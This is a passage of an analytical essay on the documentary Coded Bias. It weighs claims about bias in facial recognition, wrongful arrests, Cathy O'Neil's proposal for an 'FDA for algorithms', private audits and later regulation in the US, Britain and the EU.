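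The landlord withdrew the application, which fits O'Neil's view that people can get rid of cameras they can see and that online tracking is the subtler problem. The tenants knew about the plan and could organise against it, unlike people who are never shown a loan offer. But her contrast works less well for face identification as a whole. People can see a camera but not the watchlist behind it, and a search of stored photographs may not require a street camera. At the hearing in the film, a witness says that the FBI had reportedly used driving-licence photos from up to 18 states.

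O'Neil had written about this hidden use. e-flux's *Cathy O'Neil* excerpts a column she wrote for Bloomberg in 2017, after an earlier congressional hearing on the FBI's use of facial recognition. She objected that people were "being kept in the dark" and asked for basic facts about any sufficiently powerful algorithm: whose data it uses, what happens with the results, and how often it makes mistakes, with "the breakdown of errors by race and gender". Buolamwini and Gebru published that kind of breakdown for gender classification about a year later. O'Neil was treating face identification like the scores she criticises elsewhere. Publishing error rates would help someone facing a false match, but not the man with the jacket.

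### The industry's reply

The Security Industry Association, a trade body, criticizes the bias claims in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, last updated in July 2026. It makes the same point as Amazon about *Gender Shades* and adds that software from 2017 is now long out of date. Both points are fair. Its claim that IBM challenged the audit by reporting an error rate of 3.5% instead of 35% is less fair, because IBM got the lower figure from an updated product and counted only results above 99% confidence. In the film, Buolamwini says IBM had reproduced her original results.

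The association also criticises a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which appears in the film and did involve identification. The ACLU compared photos of the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and Rekognition falsely matched 28 members. Eleven of the 28, or 39%, were people of colour, compared with 20% of Congress. The association objects that the ACLU used an 80% confidence threshold, and that every match had to be false because there was no sign that the database contained any members of Congress. The first objection is reasonable, since Amazon reported no false matches at 99%, although the sheriff's office in Oregon had not set a threshold. The second is mistaken, because a tester has to search for people who are not in the database to find out how often a system picks the wrong person. NIST measures false positives in the same way.

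In *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, Stewart Baker (2022), a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, traces the technology's reputation for bias to a 2012 study. The best systems in that study matched 94.5% of white people and 88.7% of black people. He argues that more training data and better lighting have since closed much of the gap. At American border checks, the error rate for women fell from 1.7% in 2017 to 0.2% in 2019, below the rate for men. For the remaining errors, he recommends having a person check the match.

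Baker concedes that a border check is the easiest test, because the software compares a traveller with one passport photo, and that searching mugshots for a face from a crime scene is harder. He also argues that being "difficult to recognize" should not lead to more false arrests. He is right about the 2012 study, which measured missed matches. But false arrests come from false matches, and he doesn't discuss the large differences in false matches that NIST had reported two years before he wrote.

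The trade body's newest figures have the same gap. The trade body says that in NIST's June 2026 results, the top 100 algorithms were all over 99.5% accurate for black and white men and women, and that 99 of them were least accurate for white men. "Accuracy" here means how often the software matches two photos of the same person when the false-match rate is held at about one in a million. Because that rate is held fixed, the figures don't show whether it differs between groups.

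For false matches, the differences can still be very large. In *When it Comes to Facial Recognition*, written for the ACLU, Gerchick and Cagle (2024) cite NIST's table of one-to-one algorithms, in which one product falsely matched West African women over 65 about 3,000 times as often as Eastern European men aged 20 to 35. That is an extreme case, and a large ratio can still mean few errors. The Security Industry Association blames fraudulent Somali visa applications for much of the gap in the 2019 report, since one person applying under two names looks like a false match. This is plausible for Somalia, which NIST has since excluded, but it can't explain the West African figure because Somalia is in East Africa.

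Gerchick and Cagle mainly argue that laboratory scores do not predict results in police use. Police may search with a blurry still from a shop camera and get a list of hundreds of candidates. NIST counts a search as a success if the right person is anywhere on the list, but a detective still has to choose from it and may choose the wrong person.

### Accuracy and arrests in 2025 and 2026

The best facial recognition software has clearly improved since the film. Grother, who runs NIST's face tests, describes "broad durable gains" in slides with data up to 2026, but he lists the use of "legacy" algorithms as a risk. British police systems provide examples of both the gains and the risk.

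In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the live system that the London and South Wales forces use. At the usual setting, with 10,000 people on the watchlist, it recognised 89% of the wanted people and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. In the example of 10,000 passers-by and 2 wanted people, that gives about 1.8 true alerts and 1.7 false ones, so roughly half would be wrong instead of 98%. Results on the street have been better still. The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests and 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. The film's 98% is badly out of date for London. Eight of the 10 false alerts were for black people, which is worrying, but 10 cases are too few to measure a bias precisely. The 3 million scans matter more to the liberty argument, since the police scanned thousands of faces for every arrest.

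The system that British police use to search stored custody photos did much worse. In December 2025 the government published a laboratory test in which, at one of the lower threshold settings, the software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate for black women was 9.9%. Police chiefs had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the bias, but lowered it again after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

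Wrongful arrests also continue in the United States. Police in New Jersey jailed Nijeer Parks, a black man, for ten days in 2019 after a false match. By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight such arrests nationwide. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams over an indecent exposure, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In July, police arrested Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, for bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail before bank records showed that she had been at home in Tennessee.

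The known cases are few compared with the number of searches, as Baker says, but nobody knows how many others there are, because police do not always tell a suspect that software produced the lead. The cases also weaken his proposed safeguard. In New York, the victim picked Williams out of a set of photos, which is one of the procedures Baker recommends. Face-matching software selects people who resemble the suspect, so when it selects the wrong person, a witness or detective is likely to notice the resemblance. Evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as Lipps's bank records, is a much better check.

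## O'Neil's remedy, the film's reception and its effect on policy

In Washington, shortly before Buolamwini testifies, O'Neil tells the camera that she wants an "FDA for algorithms". It would cover any algorithm that could seriously damage a person's freedom, work or money. In the PBS transcript, she says that before releasing a system, developers should have to provide evidence that it works for society as well as making them money, that it does not discriminate by race, sex or disability, and that it is legal.

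The main change in O'Neil's proposal is timing. In Houston, teachers had to sue before anyone examined their scores properly. Under her proposal, someone would have had to show that the scores worked before a job depended on them.

In an interview with Sydney Business Insights, from the University of Sydney's business school, O'Neil adds that developers should ask whether an algorithm is better than the human process it replaces, and for whom it fails. She also wants the regulator to cover algorithms that could "screw up democracy". That would presumably include social media feeds, and checking those would be a far bigger job than checking credit scores.

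Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) used the name before O'Neil did and described such an agency two years before the hearing. Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, wanted to bar companies from selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms until the agency had found them safe and effective for their intended use. The agency could also set performance standards and order disclosure, so less dangerous systems would face lighter rules.

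Tutt was mostly worried about other systems, such as self-driving cars, surgical software and power grids, which learn from data and can fail in ways their makers did not predict. A parole questionnaire that a clerk can score by hand would hardly count as complex. O'Neil would include it because of what it can do to the person who fills it in. Her test is the better one for the cases in the film.

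Tutt draws his argument for acting early from the FDA's history. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. After thalidomide caused birth defects around the world, Congress tightened the rules on drug trials. But the harms O'Neil describes are much harder to see than a poisoning. People don't notice a credit offer that never arrives, so there may never be a scandal that forces Congress to act.

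Gossett (2020) reports in *Counteracting AI Bias* that Buolamwini and three other researchers proposed a similar idea. They called for a federal authority that would sort facial recognition systems by risk, much as the FDA sorts medical devices, and collect reports of harm after release.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Drug trials depend on agreeing beforehand what to measure. A company testing a blood-pressure pill can give it to one group and a placebo to another, then compare the readings. *Lessons from the FDA Model*, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, calls the drug regulator's task "comparatively straightforward" for this reason. A sentencing score has no agreed measure of success, so a regulator would have to choose between the two kinds of fairness in the COMPAS dispute. An essay on Cato Unbound raises a similar problem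 with scores that predict child abuse, which is how many families officials should wrongly suspect to avoid missing one abused child. A trial could count both kinds of error, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh them.

This doesn't rule out the proposal, since the FDA also makes value judgements, such as when it accepts a drug's side effect in return for a benefit. A more serious difference is that a patient who takes a pill gets both the benefit and the side effects, whereas a lender profits from a credit score while the applicant suffers from its mistakes. O'Neil's demand that a system work for society addresses this, but she doesn't explain how a regulator should weigh the lender's gain against the applicant's loss.

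Approval in one place may also not show that a score works in another. A score that predicts well in one county can predict badly in the next, where the police arrest different people for different things. The way a score is used can change too. COMPAS's developer designed it mainly to help manage offenders, and judges later saw its scores at sentencing. A regulator would therefore have to approve a score for a particular use in a particular setting, and check it again when either changed.

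The real FDA already reviews medical algorithms, and its record is not encouraging. Stanford HAI's *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* examined 130 devices that the agency approved between 2015 and 2020. For 97% of them, the evaluation used only past data. For 72%, public reports did not show whether the maker had tested the device at more than one site, and for 45% they omitted even basics such as the sample size. The researchers also used a model for detecting collapsed lungs to show that a single-site test can miss a loss of accuracy and possible bias. Even now, as Tech Policy Press' *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* notes, the FDA can clear an AI tool without proof that it improves patient outcomes. A regulator for algorithms could easily copy these lighter checks instead of the ones for drugs.

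The best argument for requiring approval before use is that it gives the regulator leverage. Meyers West and Kak (2024), in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, point out that a drug company can't enter the market until the regulator agrees, so it has a strong reason to comply. A rich technology company, by contrast, can treat a fine as an ordinary cost. But AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that approval could turn into box-ticking, or that the industry could capture the agency. That danger seems real for scores, because the companies that sell them have much more data and expertise than a new regulator would.

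Opponents of licensing worry about delay. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* objects to approval before release on the grounds that it would lead to technological stagnation. How much delay matters depends on what a system would replace. Houston would have lost little by waiting a few years for its teacher scores. But if a new tool were fairer than the judges or managers it assisted, delay would leave people with the worse process. O'Neil's question about the human process is a good way to tell these cases apart, but making the comparison takes time.

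An FDA for algorithms also fits poorly with the film's case against facial recognition, because a very accurate camera system could pass a test for bias and still track everyone who walks past. The Brooklyn tenants wanted a ban, not better evidence from their landlord's supplier, so the film makes the case for two remedies that can conflict: approval for systems that pass, and a halt to facial recognition whether it passes or not.

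### O'Neil's audits and the "cockpit"

In the absence of a regulator, O'Neil has offered companies private audits of their algorithms through her firm, ORCAA. Its best-known audit was for HireVue, which sells software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. HireVue had also analysed applicants' faces. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and Buolamwini criticised HireVue by name in a panel discussion of the film in June 2020.

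In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. At the same time, it published ORCAA's audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. The audit does not seem to have caused the change, because HireVue had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments in early 2020. The company said that facial analysis added little once its analysis of applicants' words had improved.

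Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and said it did not support such a broad conclusion. ORCAA had looked at one use, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It had not examined facial analysis or the predictions of employees' performance, which critics had attacked. The audit may have been sound within that scope, but HireVue was the client and could use a narrow finding to advertise the whole company.

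O'Neil now talks openly about the problem, at least when it involves her competitors. In July 2026 she told the Super Data Science Podcast that some of them "literally write whatever you want to hear for a fee", and that the fee is low because this isn't hard to do. She wants auditors to publish their methods and code even when the results stay private. That would expose a bad method, but it would not have solved the HireVue problem, which concerned what the auditor looked at.

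Companies also have little reason to buy an audit that might embarrass them. Soon after founding ORCAA, O'Neil visited the health-care company Optum and suggested it check its algorithms for racial bias. By her account, the executives said they would not pay for that. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth, and a news clip in *Coded Bias* reports an investigation of a UnitedHealth algorithm that gave healthier white patients priority over sicker black ones. O'Neil also said her private clients disappeared after Donald Trump's re-election, because they had usually come to her out of fear of regulators and lawsuits. This is strong evidence that private audits can't replace a regulator, since demand for them depends on having one.

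She responded by founding OCEAN, a non-profit that analyses data for lawyers representing people who say technology has harmed them. TikTok had asked her three times to help defend it against claims that it harmed young women, and she refused each time because she wanted to work for the other side.

New York City has tried making audits compulsory. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law sets no pass mark, so a tool with bad results can stay in use. Compliance also looks poor. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law gives employers so much discretion over whether it applies to them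 that outsiders can't tell.

O'Neil's newest proposal is a "cockpit" for every large algorithmic system, a panel of measures that people watch while the system runs. Its designers would list everything they could think of that might go wrong, decide what "wrong" means and track each item. A hiring cockpit might show rejection rates by sex, race, age and disability, how well the people hired do their jobs, and how often managers overturn the score.

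She wants many dials because of her time in finance. Banks used a number called value at risk, the loss a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95% of days. It doesn't measure how bad the other 5% could be, so traders could make a portfolio look safe by concentrating the risk in those days. A company could game a single fairness number in the same way, for example by equalising rejection rates between men and women while rejecting nearly all older women.

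The cockpit is a useful addition to approval before use because it could catch a system that goes wrong after release. But it doesn't address O'Neil's complaint about power if only the owner can see the dials. Her answer comes from her payday-lending case, where she built a graph that helped persuade a judge to order repayment, but nobody used the measure again. She thinks regulators should make lenders report such figures every quarter, and would like the same for hiring tools.

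### Reviews and awards

Critics liked *Coded Bias*. All 49 reviews listed on Rotten Tomatoes are positive, giving the film a score of 100%, though that score measures only the share of favourable reviews. Metacritic, which averages critics' marks, gave it 73 out of 100. The film won best international documentary at the Calgary festival and, according to ITVS, the public-television organisation behind Independent Lens, received a News and Documentary Emmy nomination in 2022.

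Critics mostly complain about how much the film tries to cover. On Rotten Tomatoes, Annlee Ellingson calls the subject too big for one film and says the documentary "struggles to connect the dots". Mind Matters' *How Toxic Bias Infiltrates Computer Code* (2020) approves of the film's proposals for government but argues that it avoids many questions about how companies use data. Massanari, in *Algorithms Aren’t the Real Problem; Culture is*, recommends the film as an introduction but finds it simplistic at times. She wanted more history, such as the racial bias of older photographic film. She also objects that the documentary ends by looking to Congress, which she says has neither the expertise nor the will to act, and which has not acted so far.

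### Whether the film changed anything

The closing scenes make it easy to overestimate what the hearing achieved. After Buolamwini's testimony, the film shows news clips announcing that San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland have banned facial recognition by city departments. But San Francisco's supervisors had voted for their ban on 14 May 2019, eight days before the hearing. The other two cities followed in June and July. Morris (2019) reports in *Proposed Federal Law Adds to the Backlash Against Facial-Recognition Technology* that three House Democrats introduced a bill on 25 July to ban the technology in federally funded public housing. The bans and the bill all preceded the film's premiere.

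The hearing did show unusual agreement. VentureBeat's *Proposed ban on facial recognition in public housing points to regulation appetite* (2019) notes support from both parties for limits on police use, and in the film the senior Republican, Jim Jordan, calls for a "time-out". O'Neil attended as a spectator. Buolamwini's research clearly reached Congress, but not through the documentary.

The film's effect on the companies' pauses is harder to judge. In June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until there was a national law. The film had already premiered at Sundance, so people at the companies could have seen or heard about it. But its first American online run began on 11 June, the day of Microsoft's announcement and a day after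 Amazon's. The murder of George Floyd on 25 May and the protests that followed explain the timing much better. Amazon had rejected Buolamwini's findings for more than a year before that.

Kantayya told Stanford HAI in September 2020 that the pauses were a "sea change", and she credited the researchers in the film and the people who took to the streets rather than herself. Buolamwini called the pauses a "tardy corporate response". In a 2021 letter to Congress, the ACLU attributed the bans and company changes to people organising.

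The film's own influence is easier to find in campaigning. Kantayya produced an Activist Toolkit, which 4S describes as a glossary with advice on starting community conversations. The Algorithmic Justice League asks supporters to host screenings. The League of Women Voters' *Film Screening of Coded Bias* describes a screening in the Los Angeles area, followed by a panel on surveillance. Red Emma's' *What Do You Know About Facial Recognition Technology?* (2023) advertises another in Baltimore, where a campaign group used the film to prepare residents for the city's planned spending on surveillance technology.

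These events show that campaigners found the film useful, but not that it changed a law. There seems to be no published study comparing viewers' opinions before and after they saw it, and people who come to a campaign screening may already agree with the campaign.

### What became of the demands

Congress has not passed a moratorium. The first bill, from June 2020, would have stopped federal agencies from using facial recognition and withheld certain police grants from states and cities that did not do the same. Its sponsors called it a moratorium, but it had no time limit, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020). The sponsors tried again in 2021 and 2023. According to Truthout's *Warren, Sanders Want to Ban Racist Facial Recognition Tools From Government Use*, the 2023 version also covered voice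 and gait recognition and would have let people sue over illegal use of their data.

More than a dozen American cities passed bans on facial recognition, but some did not last. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and let its police use it again in 2022. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that, despite bans in San Francisco and Austin, officers there had asked police elsewhere to run searches for them.

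In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission. A year later it allowed the technology again, but only with software approved by a state purchasing office. The office can approve only software that NIST has tested, that finds at least 98% of true matches, and that shows "minimal performance variations" between groups such as races and sexes. Virginia replaced a ban with something close to the FDA for algorithms that O'Neil proposes. But the 98% requirement limits only missed matches, and the law sets no numerical limit on false ones.

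Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, but IBM signed a contract in 2023 to build a biometrics system for the British government that included face matching. The US federal government's use of facial recognition has also grown. In 2025 the news site 404 Media revealed that immigration officers had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people in the street from their faces. According to a government document, people could not refuse a scan and the photos could be kept for 15 years. This is close to what the film warned about, though the film showed scanning from a van rather than a phone.

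In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The supplier had made this harder by keeping its training data secret. After the ruling, police forces rewrote their policies and expanded their use of the technology. The government did not begin consulting on a dedicated legal framework until December 2025, and the following month it announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

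The European Union went furthest. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in serious crimes. A country must pass its own law to use the exceptions, and a court or independent authority normally has to authorise each use in advance. The Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

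Few of these rules require what O'Neil asked for, an outside decision before use that a system is good enough:

| Rule | Who checks before use |
|---|---|
| Virginia, police face searches | A state office approves the software, using NIST's tests |
| New York City, hiring tools | A private auditor tests for bias, but there is no pass mark |
| Britain, live facial recognition | The police force assesses and authorises its own use |
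| EU, live facial recognition by police | A court or independent authority approves the use |
| EU, high-risk hiring and credit systems (from December 2027) | The developer assesses its own system |
| EU, high-risk face identification systems (from December 2027) | The developer, if it follows official standards in full; otherwise an outside body |

Even the European duties may miss some of the systems that worry O'Neil most. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a risk questionnaire that adds up points might not be covered. O'Neil noticed a similar limit in the new Illinois audit law, which she said covers AI systems and "maybe not all algorithmic systems".
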